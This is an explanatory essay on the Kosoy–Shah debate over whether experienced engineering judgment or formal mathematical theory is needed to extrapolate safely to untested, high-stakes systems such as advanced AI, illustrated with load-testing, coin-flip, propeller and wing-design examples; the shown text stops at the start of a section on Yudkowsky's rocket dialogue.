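# Engineering intuition and formal theory in extrapolating to untested, high-stakes systems

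## The question and its terms

Engineers regularly build things that nobody has built before, such as a longer bridge span, a faster aircraft, or a program for a new task. They seldom have a mathematical proof that the new thing will work. They rely on trained judgment, calculation, tests of parts and small models, and the record of earlier designs, and when the new thing fails they usually repair it and try again. They can't do this when nobody can try the system before depending on it and a failure would be unacceptable. They then need grounds for confidence beforehand, and people who think about such systems disagree about whether the judgment of experienced builders is enough or a formal theory is needed.

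### An exchange about extrapolation

Two AI safety researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah, had this disagreement in early 2020 in the comments on a post by Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field. The post, first published on 7 April 2018, defined an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it makes mistakes. Christiano himself called the definition extremely imprecise, and Kosoy thought it too imprecise to build safety on. She wanted a mathematical condition on what a system does, with a proof that a given design meets it. Shah doubted that anyone could write down assumptions about a complicated environment that were both true and exact enough for such a proof.

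The two then moved from alignment to engineering in general. Kosoy compared building a superintelligent AI to sending a spaceship to Mars. Engineers can test the modules on Earth, she argued, but they need theoretical knowledge to know what they can conclude from those tests: "Without theory you cannot extrapolate." Shah answered that whatever lets people extrapolate "need not be expressed in math with theorems". He said he usually wrote code without proving it correct and still seemed to do well on new coding problems. When Kosoy joked that she had made a sandwich that morning without a mathematical theory, Shah replied seriously that she had extrapolated too, since the ingredients had presumably never been in exactly that arrangement before. He saw no difference in kind between that and an informal argument about the risks of AI. Kosoy responded at length in an essay, *The Reasonable Effectiveness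 of Mathematics*, on how the sandwich case differs from AI.

The careers of Kosoy and Shah do not divide them neatly into a theorist and an engineer. When Filan (2022) interviewed Kosoy in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she had worked in software engineering for over 15 years and had turned to AI alignment about seven years earlier. She was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours foundational theory. According to MATS's *Vanessa Kosoy*, she is now research lead at the research group CORAL, directs AI research at ALTER, and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2019, when he was interviewed for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. CHAI's *Rohin Shah* lists his interests as including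 programming languages, algorithms and complexity theory, all fields with many theorems. By December 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him, he headed Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence.

Kosoy and Shah both hold milder views than their best-known lines suggest. Kosoy wrote that confidence in safety comes from theory and empirical tests together, and that theory's share has to grow as the stakes rise and the undertaking becomes more unusual. Shah separated the advice to look for proofs from the prediction that things will go badly without them, and cared mainly about the prediction. Kosoy said she was making both claims to some degree, and called the prediction plausible but far from certain.

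### Interpolation and extrapolation

Extrapolating means inferring how a system will behave outside the conditions in which anyone has observed it or a similar system. Interpolating means inferring how it will behave between observed conditions. The two carry very different risks, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that engineers load a platform with up to 10 tonnes and measure how far it sags, using a gauge that reads to a tenth of a millimetre. Write *x* for the load in tonnes and *y* for the sag in millimetres. Two formulas fit every reading:

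| Load (tonnes) | Sag if *y* = 2*x* (mm) | Sag if *y* = 2*x* + (*x*/20)⁶ (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 7.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| 40 | 80.0 | 144.0 |
| 60 | 120.0 | 849.0 |

An engineer who has readings at 5 and 10 tonnes and wants the sag at 7.5 can use either formula and get practically the same answer. At 40 tonnes the two answers differ by 64 millimetres. More readings below 10 tonnes would not help the engineer choose, because the formulas differ there by at most 0.016 millimetres, too little for the gauge to register. A finer gauge would detect this extra term, but there would always be another term too small for it to detect in that range. With a twelfth power in place of the sixth, the gap is less than 0.0003 millimetres at 10 tonnes and more than four metres at 40.

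So the engineer cannot tell from the readings alone what happens at 40 tonnes. She also needs something like knowledge of how this kind of steel behaves under heavy stress. Kosoy and Shah both accept that extrapolation needs some such basis, but they disagree about what form it must take, particularly whether someone must be able to write it down as mathematics.

A theorem does not fill the gap merely because it concerns curve-fitting. In the comments on *The Extrapolation Problem*, a forum post about neural networks, one commenter argued that networks must be able to extrapolate, since mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any function. Another replied that the proofs he had seen work by interpolation. This is true of the standard results, which concern continuous functions on a bounded range of inputs. A suitable network can match either column of the table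 as closely as desired up to 10 tonnes, but the theorems give no reason to prefer one column beyond that.

Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, points to theories that scientists used to predict phenomena nobody had yet observed, and draws on the physicist David Deutsch to explain how this is possible. Such a theory explains what produces the readings, in addition to fitting a curve to them.

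Such an account holds only within a *regime*, which is a range of conditions, for instance of size, speed, temperature or capability, in which the same causes dominate a system's behaviour. If the right-hand formula in the table is the true one, the term 2*x* accounts for nearly all of the sag at small loads, but the other term is larger above about 42 tonnes. A prediction from 5 tonnes to 12 goes beyond the data but stays within the regime, whereas one from 10 tonnes to 60 also leaves the regime and fails for that reason.

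Whether a system has been tested on "anything like it" depends on which differences matter, and deciding that is already a judgment about causes. The exact position of every slice in Shah's sandwich is new, but the sandwich is thoroughly familiar in the ways that matter. Checking the range of each quantity separately can also mislead. A bridge may have carried heavy traffic on calm days and light traffic in storms, but never heavy traffic in a storm. A system can also be familiar in one respect and new in another. Shah told Wiblin that he expects the capabilities of AI models to advance fairly smoothly with the computing power and labour that go into them, but that a model's tendency to misbehave can shift considerably from one version to the next.

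### Intuition, and three things called theory

In this debate, engineering intuition means trained judgment that a person can only partly put into words, together with rules of thumb that nobody derived from an explicit model. For example, a builder may follow a definite rule that sets a beam's depth as a fraction of its length, without knowing why the rule works or where it would stop working.

Mathematics is better distinguished from intuition by how easily other people can check the result than by the kind of person or thinking involved. Kosoy's essay *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics* describes anyone who uses mathematics as working on three levels at once: unconscious intuition, conscious reasoning in words, and calculation. A mathematician who commented on the essay thought that even this made his subject sound too tidy, since research in pure mathematics feels fuzzy and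 intuitive for most of the way. Kosoy agreed, but replied that two mathematicians can settle whether a finished proof is valid far more easily than two people can settle whether an informal argument is sound, let alone a hunch.

"Theory" is harder to define, and at one point in the exchange Shah said he was struggling to see what Kosoy meant by it. The word is used for at least three different things.

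An *explicit model* is a stated set of assumptions and relations from which other people can derive predictions. A *formal theory* is an explicit model written in mathematics, whose users get their results by calculation or proof. The formula *y* = 2*x* is a very small one. The word "stated" matters because much of Kosoy and Shah's disagreement about everyday programming is over whether reasoning that someone could spell out, but has not, counts as theory. Asked whether she would prove theorems before writing code to look for an item in a list, Kosoy said that she would not, but that she could explain every step and turn the explanation into a proof if she wanted to. Shah described the same activity as using an intuitive model of the programming language.

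A *safety proof* is a theorem that a system will not fail in a stated way if stated assumptions hold. Suppose the platform collapses once it sags by more than 200 millimetres. If *y* = 2*x* holds for all loads up to 60 tonnes, the sag never exceeds 120 millimetres, so no load in that range will make the platform collapse. The proof is valid, but nobody has checked its assumption above 10 tonnes. If the other formula describes the real platform, it will collapse well before 60 tonnes.

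A *machine-checked proof about code*, which engineers call formal verification, has a narrower subject. Programmers write an exact specification of what a program should do and a proof that the code meets it, and separate software checks every step of the proof. For the platform, it could establish that the control software always computes 2*x* correctly, but this would help little if the steel followed the other formula. Kosoy, who said she had no personal experience with the technique, treated it as a side benefit. In her account, a mathematical theory shows that an algorithm is safe, and verification then rules out bugs in its implementation.

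Because these are separate things, a person can distrust safety proofs and go on using explicit models every day. Take an engineer who regards the 60-tonne proof as worthless. She can still use *y* = 2*x* to plan her next test. The formula gives a sag of 40.0 millimetres at 20 tonnes. She loads the platform to 20 tonnes, reads 41.0, and stops, because a discrepancy ten times the resolution of the gauge means that something is at work which the formula omits. The model has earned its keep without any theorem about safety. (It could do so only because she was able to raise the load in stages.)

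This is roughly Shah's position. He told Kosoy that he was arguing against "theoretical safety guarantees", not theory in general, and he objected more to the assumptions than to the proofs. He said he would change his mind considerably if someone wrote down assumptions that he found realistic and that captured what safety means well enough for a program to sort safe AI systems from unsafe ones. He would probably not need the accompanying theorem. Kosoy granted that the assumptions behind applied mathematics are often false in practice, but she proposed more analysis to find out how far from true they can be before the result no longer holds.

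### Untested and high-stakes

A system can be *untested* in two ways. The first is that its parts have never run together. Each module of the Mars spaceship, for example, has been tested on Earth, but the first complete flight is the mission itself. The second is that the whole system has run, but never in the regime where it will have to work, as with a platform that has carried 10 tonnes and must carry 40. In the first case, parts that behave well separately may interfere with one another. In the second, a cause that was too weak to notice may become dominant. Shah gave Wiblin an example of interference from his own work on Gemini, Google's AI model, which has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once. He said that a change developers make for safety will have effects on other requirements that they "totally did not anticipate".

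*High-stakes* also covers two conditions, that nobody can undo the failure and that nobody can absorb the loss. The two often occur together, but not always. A space agency cannot recover a crashed probe, but it may have the money to send another. Making sandwiches is at the low-stakes end, since a cook can keep trying as long as time and ingredients last. Kosoy's essay puts much of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, near the same end. She argues that the field got far with only modest use of mathematical theory because it relied on extensive trial and error, which costs much less in software than in hardware.

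A system that is only untested or only high-stakes is manageable. A new feature in a photo application is untested but harmless, and a road bridge of a standard type is high-stakes but has thousands of predecessors. The hard cases are both untested and high-stakes, and people may disagree about which systems those are. In 2019 Shah told AI Impacts that, as an extremely rough estimate, there was a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by acting against people, even if those mainly concerned with the long-term future did no further work on the problem. His main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually, so researchers could correct a system as they went along. Someone who expects this is in effect denying that the first full use of such a system has to succeed.

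There are three positions on the systems that do belong there. The first, which is close to Shah's, is that experienced practitioners can extrapolate well enough from judgment, informal argument and tests, without theorems. The second, Kosoy's, is that a system without precedent needs an explicit theory, mathematical as far as possible, to establish what can safely be inferred from tests on smaller or simpler things. The third, which neither of them defended, is that even judgment and theory together are not enough until a design has a *service record*, meaning the hours or uses it has accumulated in real operation and the failures observed in that time.

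## The case that practitioners extrapolate without theorems

Shah said that he solves new programming problems without proofs, and he thought the same was true of his students and of Kosoy. He argued that something other than theorems lets programmers extrapolate from old problems to new ones. If so, Kosoy's claim that nobody can extrapolate without theory is false at least for programming, unless "theory" covers more than mathematics.

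Shah then argued that people who do try for proofs will seldom get useful ones. A proof about a real-world system needs assumptions about the world, and it is very hard to find assumptions that hold where many things interact. He gave the example of a designer who proves a bridge safe against the forces she has thought of, then loses it to resonance, which she had not considered. He said that in such complex settings people either prove nothing or prove something from false assumptions. He did not think the success of mathematics in physics counted against this, because physicists aim to describe observations and need not assume much about complicated surroundings. In 2019 he had told AI Impacts that proving an AI system aligned or beneficial seemed to him a "basically impossible task".

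Kosoy proposed a hypothetical theorem that the usual way of training a neural network can efficiently learn any smooth function, meaning roughly one where small changes in the input make only small changes in the output. Shah guessed that any such theorem would fail in one of two ways. It might require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If ten examples cover one input well enough, six inputs need a million, and a photograph has many thousands of inputs. Otherwise, the smoothness condition would rule out most of the tasks for which people use networks, since many important functions jump at a threshold, as a program does when it contains an "if". Kosoy replied that smoothness was only an example, that in tasks that sort inputs into classes it usually amounts to requiring a gap between the classes, and that Shah's guess was at least open to refutation.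 Shah said that he would not put much faith in the abstract argument by itself and that his pessimism came mostly from having seen theory fail in practice, which makes his case against proofs an extrapolation from experience.

Finally, the argument goes, people who reason informally have more assumptions to choose from. Mathematicians have notation for a limit on how fast a function's output can change, but none for Shah's example, "a human thinking for a day is safe". Someone who can use both kinds of assumption is more likely to find one that is mostly true. On this view, an informal argument from a true premise can deserve more trust than a valid proof whose premise is false.

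Shah also pointed out that people who worry about AI extrapolate informally themselves. The best-known arguments that advanced AI will go badly without a proof of safety contain no mathematical theory. Kosoy accepted such arguments as valid evidence, but she thought they had left most of the big questions far from settled and could not settle them alone. She and Shah still disagreed about how much weight to give informal reasoning about unprecedented systems.

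### Kosoy's replies about programming

Kosoy disputed that programmers work without theory. She said she could turn her reasoning about a simple search into a proof, which would go something like this. The program compares the wanted item with each entry of a list in turn. If it has checked the first *k* entries without a match, the item is not among them. If the next entry doesn't match either, the item is not among the first *k* + 1. So if the program reaches the end without a match, the item is not in the list. A programmer who explains the search this way has given a proof by induction without the formal notation. Kosoy added that mathematicians do much the same. Very few write proofs that a computer can check, and the rest write enough for a competent colleague to fill in the missing steps.

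This weakens programming as evidence for unaided judgment when such an explanation is available, but Kosoy did not show that one always is. A programmer who joins two large systems may rely on a sense of how each behaves under heavy use that she cannot derive from anything, and her success would still support Shah's position.

Kosoy's more important examples were algorithms she chooses because somebody has proved that they work. They included methods for solving systems of linear equations, pairing up the points of a network, and finding the rotation that best lines up two sets of points. Some examples concern the physical world, such as the Kalman filter, which estimates the position or speed of a moving object from noisy measurements. These cases show that a programmer can depend heavily on theorems without proving any herself. Shah can still object that nobody has proved that the surrounding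 program is correct or that the algorithm suits the problem. His objection about assumptions also applies to the Kalman filter, because its guarantees depend on how the object moves and what the noise is like. Kosoy's answer was again to analyse how far such assumptions can be wrong.

She also observed that programmers sometimes verify code formally when a failure would be serious. This shows that proofs about programs are possible, but not that programmers who skip them extrapolate badly.

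Neither Shah nor Kosoy had figures on how often unproved programs fail. Shah wondered whether he was assuming that other people think as he does, and Kosoy attributed the disagreement to different experience. Even if Shah's experience is typical, his evidence has another weakness, because programmers can usually run new code and correct it before anyone relies on it. A good record on new problems is therefore partly a record of successful repairs.

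### Putting informal assumptions into mathematics

Kosoy argued that mathematics does have room for an assumption like "a human thinking for a day is safe". A theorist chooses which things in the world her model treats as basic, and what she can express depends on that choice. Suppose someone has proved that a certain kind of neural network can learn any function in a set *F* to a given accuracy. Let *h* be the function from a situation to the action a person would choose after a day's thought. If *h* belongs to *F* and is safe in some formal sense, for example that its actions never lose much long-term value, then a network trained to imitate the person is safe as well. Kosoy called this example trivial apart from the theorem about networks, but expected more substantial results in more complex settings.

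Shah answered that a theory about the AI system somebody is building must be about neural networks, and that a day of human thought cannot be described in those terms. He agreed that a theorist could connect the two by adding assumptions, such as that *h* belongs to *F*, but he expected to find at least one of those assumptions implausible.

Kosoy is right that the sentence can appear in a mathematical argument, but calling a day's thought *h* adds no evidence that it is safe, and nobody knows whether *h* belongs to *F*. The formal version does give us a reason to examine the word "accuracy" more closely. A network might agree with the person in all but one situation in ten thousand and cause a catastrophe in that one, so the theorem is useful only if it limits the harm from such disagreements as well as their number. Someone who argues informally that an imitation is safe because the person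 is safe also assumes that this harm is limited, and may not notice the assumption.

Shah's assumption is also plausible partly because it is vague. People have watched many humans think for a day, which is good evidence about ordinary people with ordinary means, but much weaker evidence about a person whose conclusions a very powerful machine will act on. Deciding whether the assumption covers that case requires stating it more precisely, and the precise version may be no easier to believe than a mathematical assumption.

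### The coin example

Shah used an example about coins to defend settling for less than a guarantee. The choice was between aiming only for an AI that tries to do what its operator wants and aiming for a fuller solution, such as Kosoy's. He said the example illustrated why someone might prefer a riskier option that is easier to build, but was not a proper model of the choice.

Somebody will flip a fair coin 21 times, and a player has to say whether there were more heads than tails. By default the player sees nothing, but she can try to build one of two machines. Machine A is easy to build and reports every flip, with a 1 percent chance of misreading each one. Machine B reports every flip perfectly but has only a 50 percent chance of being ready in time. Shah concluded that A is a much better plan.

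The arithmetic supports him. If the player guesses whenever B is not ready, her chance of answering correctly with B is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 percent. With A it is about 96.6 percent. Machine A misreads at least one flip in about 19 percent of games, but usually without changing the majority. The true count is 11 to 10 in 33.6 percent of games. Misreadings reverse the result in about 9.5 percent of those, which adds 3.2 percentage points of wrong answers. Reversing a count of 12 to 9 takes at least two misreadings, so such games add less than 0.2 points, and wider margins add almost nothing.

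The player could be badly wrong about A's error rate and still be right to choose it:

| Chance that A misreads a flip | A names the majority correctly | B, with a guess if not ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.6% | 75% |
| 5% | 87.6% | 75% |
| 10% | 80.6% | 75% |
| 15% | 75.5% | 75% |
| 20% | 71.1% | 75% |

All the figures for A assume that each misreading is independent of the others and of how the coins fell. Without independence, the error rate does not determine how often A is right. At 1 percent per flip, A makes 0.21 misreadings per game on average. If no game had more than one misreading, and each occurred on the winning side of an 11 to 10 count, every misreading would reverse a result and A would be right in only 79 percent of games. At 2 percent, the worst possible pattern brings A down to about 62 percent, well below B. Such a pattern is far-fetched for a coin reader but plausible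 for a device that somebody is trying to defeat, since a saboteur would interfere where it changes the outcome. Dependence can also make A more accurate. A machine that misreads all 21 flips in one game out of a hundred, and none in the rest, has the same 1 percent error rate but is right 99 percent of the time.

The player could measure A's error rate by having it read a few thousand flips whose results she knows, and could check the same readings for errors that occur together. The builder of an unprecedented system has no such readings from the conditions it will have to work in. She can test its parts separately, but those tests will not show whether one cause could make several parts fail at once. The builder is also guessing when she puts the chance of finishing the better design at 50 percent.

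Kosoy did not dispute the arithmetic, but she had difficulty saying what machine A would be in practice. She listed 14 features of a scheme she had designed to solve the whole alignment problem, and said she could not tell which of them the easier goal would require. Shah sorted some of them for her, but she did not understand his answer and they did not discuss it further. She agreed elsewhere that under time pressure a mixture of unrealistic models, data and informal reasoning might be the better compromise, but she wanted people to keep working towards realistic models and to prepare fallbacks. In the coin game, this would mean trying to build B while keeping A in reserve. The player would then be right about 98.3 percent of the time, provided that she has the resources for both and that work on B does not delay A. If she could postpone the game until B was ready, she would not need to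 accept A's errors.

### Propellers and wings

Aircraft engineers have often had to design without an adequate theory, and they have had a method for obtaining the figures they lacked. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian of technology, devoted a chapter of *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) to one example, the propeller tests of William Durand and Everett Lesley. Builders of ship propellers had relied on decades of trial and error and on recipes that varied between workshops. This was tolerable because a ship with a poor propeller still moves, but aircraft designers needed something better, and no existing theory was good enough.

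Durand and Lesley worked at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926, as Painter (2023) recounts in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*. They had a $4,000 contract from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, and a small wind tunnel they had built on campus. They described a blade's shape by a few quantities, such as its twist, and tested 125 propellers in families that differed in these quantities. They also varied the airstream and rotation speeds. Aircraft engineers used the resulting large catalogue of data for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes. Vincenti called the method parameter variation.

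This supports Shah up to a point. Designers got reliable answers about unbuilt propellers without a theory that explained the figures. But a designer whose blade fell between two that Durand and Lesley had tested was interpolating, and she could not rely on the catalogue alone for blades or speeds outside the range of the tests. The method also quickly becomes expensive. Testing every combination of five characteristics, at three values each, would require 243 models, and ten characteristics would require 59,049. So someone has to decide beforehand which characteristics matter, and that requires some idea of how a propeller works.

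Durand and Lesley had to extrapolate from the wind tunnel to flight. They checked this extrapolation by comparing propellers in flight with tunnel models of similar form, and published the comparison in 1926. According to Painter, their data became even more influential after the 1930s, when pilots could change a propeller's pitch in flight. Presumably the data carried over because such a propeller behaves at each setting roughly like one with fixed blades. Durand did not oppose theory. Painter credits him with helping to move American engineering away from cut-and-try methods, and his later work included the six-volume *Aerodynamic Theory*.

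A design that engineers develop by testing can also depend on features of the test that they did not set out to study. In 1928, NACA engineers found in a wind tunnel that their cowling No. 10, a cover for an air-cooled engine, greatly reduced drag. It later performed well on the Curtiss Hawk AT-5A and the Lockheed Air Express, but according to NASA's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, it would not have done nearly so well on a Stinson.

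Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001) describes a theory that misled designers during his own engineering career. In January 1946 Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology published calculations of the drag on triangular wings at supersonic speed. Each wing was thickest along a ridge running across it, and Puckett, who treated air as frictionless, found that moving the ridge far enough forward would greatly reduce the drag. Vincenti's group, which had one of the first large supersonic wind tunnels in the United States, built two such wings, one with its ridge 20 percent of the way back from the leading edge and the other with its ridge halfway back. In tests at about one and a half times the speed of sound, the wing with the forward ridge had more drag than the other, contrary to Puckett's prediction.

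The engineers suspected friction, which depends on whether the thin layer of air next to the wing flows smoothly or breaks up into eddies. They spent about a month adapting a British technique to test this. They coated the wings with a liquid that dries faster under turbulent air, ran the tunnel, and dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck where the surface was still wet. Air flowed smoothly over about three quarters of the wing with the ridge halfway back, but over only about a quarter of the one with the ridge farther forward. Moving the ridge forward had reduced the drag due to pressure, as Puckett had calculated, but had increased the drag due to friction by more.

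Puckett's result is an example of what Shah warned about, a correct calculation from a false assumption. It ranked the two designs in the wrong order, and only a test revealed this. Vincenti's group still used the theory afterwards rather than falling back on intuition. Because they knew which assumption was false, they knew where to look, and the pressures that Puckett's theory gave for each part of the wing agreed well with where they found smooth and turbulent air. The theory was a poor guide to which wing to build, but it helped them work out what had gone wrong. That diagnosis depended on having a wind tunnel, where a wrong prediction delayed the engineers by a few weeks.

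### Engineering as the use of heuristics

Billy Vaughn Koen, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, generalised from cases like these to the whole of engineering. According to *Structure* (2014), a magazine for structural engineers, he had studied engineers' everyday reasoning for some 40 years. In his book *Discussion of the Method* (2003), he defined the engineering method as using heuristics to bring about "the best change in a poorly understood situation" with the available resources. A heuristic is anything that gives plausible help with a problem but that nobody can ultimately justify and that may fail. Koen claimed that the engineering method and the use of heuristics are the same thing. His reason, according to *Systems Engineering Heuristics* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, was that engineers can never know everything about how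 what they build will interact with an uncertain world.

If Koen is right, waiting for a theorem that removes all doubt is not engineering. But he defined heuristics very broadly. *Engineering's Relationship To Science* (2014) describes his view as radically sceptical because it treats all knowledge, including scientific knowledge, as fallible. Puckett's equations and a carpenter's rule for the depth of a beam would then both be heuristics. Kosoy could accept this and still argue that an unprecedented system requires mathematical heuristics, because other people can check what follows from them.

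Koen's definition also concerns the best change engineers can make with the resources they have, but the best available design may still be too dangerous to use. This hardly matters for a propeller, because the designer can try her best one and improve it later. Where the first failure would be unacceptable, a designer also needs to know how likely the best available design is to fail, and calling her method heuristic does not give her that probability.

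## The case that unprecedented systems need theory

Kosoy argues that people need more theory as the stakes rise and the undertaking becomes stranger, which leaves room for trial and error when a task is low-stakes or familiar. The argument rests on a limit of testing. An engineer who tests a module of the Mars spaceship on Earth learns only how it behaves on Earth. To conclude anything about Mars, she has to know which differences between the two places affect the module. She cannot learn that from the tests alone, so Kosoy concludes that she needs theory.

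Kosoy argues that theory can also reveal dangers that nobody had in mind. When Shah gave resonance as an example of something a bridge designer might leave out of her proof, Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the equations of motion for an oscillator. On this view, a designer who works from those equations will find resonance without needing a complete list of failure modes, as long as her assumptions about the outside forces are realistic.

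### The sandwich question

Shah wanted to know why Kosoy trusted her extrapolation about the sandwich but not informal arguments about AI risk. He saw one possible answer, that AI is more complex, but thought she meant something else.

A reader of the essay she wrote in reply gave an example that shows why complexity is the wrong answer. Hitting a target with a stone involves equations of motion that are much harder than long division, yet people throw well without any theory and need lessons before they can divide. The reader's explanation was that evolution had prepared the human brain for throwing, whereas exact division had never mattered to our ancestors' survival.

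Kosoy's essay starts with the physicist Eugene Wigner, who thought the usefulness of mathematics in the natural sciences was close to a miracle. She wanted to explain this usefulness because the explanation should also show when to expect mathematics to help. She argued that to solve a practical problem, a person observes the world, thinks of models that might explain the observations, judges how probable each model is, and works out what the likely ones predict. The brain can do all this unaided, much of it unconsciously. Mathematics adds a language for stating the models and tools for getting predictions out of them. Its terms are more exact than those of ordinary language, and people developed it deliberately to answer questions about the world, whereas ordinary language evolved partly for playing social games. Kosoy derived five advantages from these two differences.

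Putting an argument into mathematics lets both other people and the person making it check the reasoning. Other people can then build on it, which helps knowledge accumulate over generations. Will Petillo, introducing his *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, similarly observes that anyone can join a loose discussion of whether an AI has goals, but that disagreements there become "a clash of intuitions". Checking one's own reasoning is useful because people hold some beliefs for reasons they are unaware of, and those reasons may have more to do with conforming to a group than with finding the truth.

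Mathematics also lets people calculate exact quantities and run simulations. A calculation can predict where a projectile will land more precisely than someone with a good feel for how objects move, and a computer can follow a model through far more steps than a person can. Kosoy added that precision helps only when the model is very accurate. For AI, she expected mostly models whose parameters people can estimate to within about a factor of ten. Simulations are similarly limited because they can only work out the consequences of their programmers' assumptions.

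The fifth advantage is that people who think mathematically start with better guesses about which explanations are likely. This advantage is the most directly relevant to untested systems, because an engineer can't determine by checking or calculating which of two models to believe when both fit her data.

Kosoy did not say which advantage mattered most. She admitted that, by her own standards, she should have built a mathematical theory to make the essay's arguments rigorous. Her case for mathematics is instead an informal argument about a very broad question, the kind of reasoning Shah was defending.

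### What a better starting guess is worth

A *prior* is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Kosoy argued that a better prior lowers *sample complexity*, the number of observations someone needs to reach a conclusion of a given reliability.

Suppose each observation is twice as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each observation then doubles the odds on the hypothesis. If a true hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 in 100, its odds are 1 to 99. Six observations bring them to 64 to 99, and a seventh brings them to 128 to 99, which is better than even. A true hypothesis that starts at 1 in a million has odds of 1 to 999,999. Nineteen observations bring them to 524,288 to 999,999, and the twentieth brings them above even.

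| Confidence wanted | Observations needed from 1 in 100 | Observations needed from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Better than even | 7 | 20 |
| 99% | 14 | 27 |
| 99.9999% | 27 | 40 |

With the better prior, reaching any given level of confidence takes 13 fewer observations. That hardly matters to a programmer who can run a test every minute, but it spares an engineer 13 launches if each observation requires launching a spacecraft.

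Kosoy argued that mathematics supplies the better prior because simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true and mathematics is the right language for measuring simplicity. Solomonoff induction formalizes this idea by halving a hypothesis's prior probability for each binary digit added to the shortest computer program that expresses it. Offsetting each extra digit therefore takes one more of the doubling observations described above. "The river spirit was angry" is a short explanation of a flood in ordinary language, but a program would have to specify how an angry spirit's mind works. Kosoy blamed the brain's built-in prior for the thousands of years that people spent explaining nature in such terms.

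She acknowledged that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that scientists do not measure the length of their hypotheses. One commenter asked how people could have acquired a new prior from experience, when a prior is what they have before seeing the evidence. Another answered that even the brain's original prior gives some probability to the hypothesis that the universe runs on mathematics, and that the success of physics has since raised it. On this account, people learned to prefer mathematical explanations by generalising from experience, so they have good grounds for the preference in physics, where they got that experience, and weaker grounds elsewhere.

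The calculation also assumes that the observations can distinguish the hypotheses. The platform readings could not, so they don't change the odds between the two formulas. Kosoy wrote that someone with a poor prior will still reach the right answer eventually, unless the prior is dogmatic. That is true only if informative observations are available. Without them, the engineer's belief about 60 tonnes is her prior. She would probably prefer *y* = 2*x* because it is simpler, and if the other formula were true, she would be wrong even though every reading fit hers.

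### Where unaided judgment is good enough

Kosoy named three differences between making sandwiches and dealing with AI risk. They are best understood as differences in how good a person's untrained prior is and how easily she can correct it.

The first difference is familiarity. Making a sandwich resembles tasks that people faced throughout prehistory, and Kosoy thought that a person from almost any culture or period could easily learn it. Even understanding the question of AI risk takes years of study and depends on knowledge that generations built up.

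Sandwiches are also judged by human taste, so a cook can rely on her own. Kosoy said the same of sculpture, which takes years to learn but has to please the human eye. One commenter doubted that taste is beyond science, since people have worked out scientifically what is safe to eat. Even if the commenter is right, tasting the sandwich is quicker than applying any theory of flavour. AI risk, by contrast, raises questions about what kinds of intelligent agents can exist, and a prior adapted to human beings may be a poor guide to them.

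This second difference is less clear when the aim is to make an AI do what people want, because that is partly a question about people. Kosoy replied that a promising approach should not depend on many detailed human characteristics, or it would be complex and fragile. But if a solution does need detailed knowledge of people, intuition about people will be more useful than her comparison suggests.

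The last difference is how serious the consequences of mistakes are, and Kosoy's example of deep learning separates it from the other two. Neural networks are neither familiar nor human-centred, so the remaining explanation for the field's progress with so little theory is that researchers could use trial and error without serious consequences. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* describes the same development from a mathematical point of view. Mathematics and statistics once guided machine learning research, but they now provide little immediate insight into its latest breakthroughs, and the systems have acquired capabilities that existing theory did not predict.

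This concession implies that builders can make a lot of progress on an unfamiliar system with little theory if they are free to keep testing it, but builders of untested, high-stakes systems don't have that freedom.

### Objections from mathematics and biology

The mathematician who told Kosoy that mathematical research feels fuzzy and intuitive also doubted that mathematics is less human-centred than ordinary language. The commenter argued that mathematics is a human activity with a history, and that it is hard to say why "1 + 2 = 3" should be more objective than "Seattle is in Washington". The commenter wanted advanced mathematics to be necessary for AI safety, but was unsure that it would be. Kosoy granted that mathematics is probably human-centred to some degree, but thought it much less so than ordinary language, because many of its concepts came from physics and engineering, where people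 selected them for describing the world efficiently.

Her defence thus relies on the fields where mathematics has worked best. Another commenter reversed Wigner's phrase and pointed to the unreasonable *ineffectiveness* of mathematics outside physics, for example in biology. Garte, Marshall and Kauffman (2025) develop the same objection in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences*. They argue that living things have resisted precise mathematical laws because nobody can construct a Laplacian model of life, in which a complete description of the present determines the future, and because set theory fails to capture the creative nature of evolution.

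An engineer usually needs less than Laplace's kind of model, since she can know that the platform will stand from an upper limit on its sag, without predicting every vibration. The point about evolution is more serious for Kosoy. If a system can produce possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand, the true hypothesis may be missing from everyone's prior, and then the calculation with doubling odds cannot begin. The commenter who raised biology suggested that Wigner was mostly thinking of differential equations, and that theoretical computer science might suit living things better. That is a reason to keep looking for a theory of such systems, but it is not itself a theory. Kosoy's principle identifies when builders need a theory but does not guarantee that they will find one, and people disagree about whether intelligence will turn out to be more like physics or biology.

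Kosoy later said she still stood by her essay, but she observed that none of the main participants in the debate seemed to have changed their views much.

### Aiming at the Moon

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for theory on different grounds in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue published by MIRI. Kosoy's engineers have a design and need theory to interpret their tests of it, whereas Yudkowsky argues that without theory, engineers may not have a design that could work.

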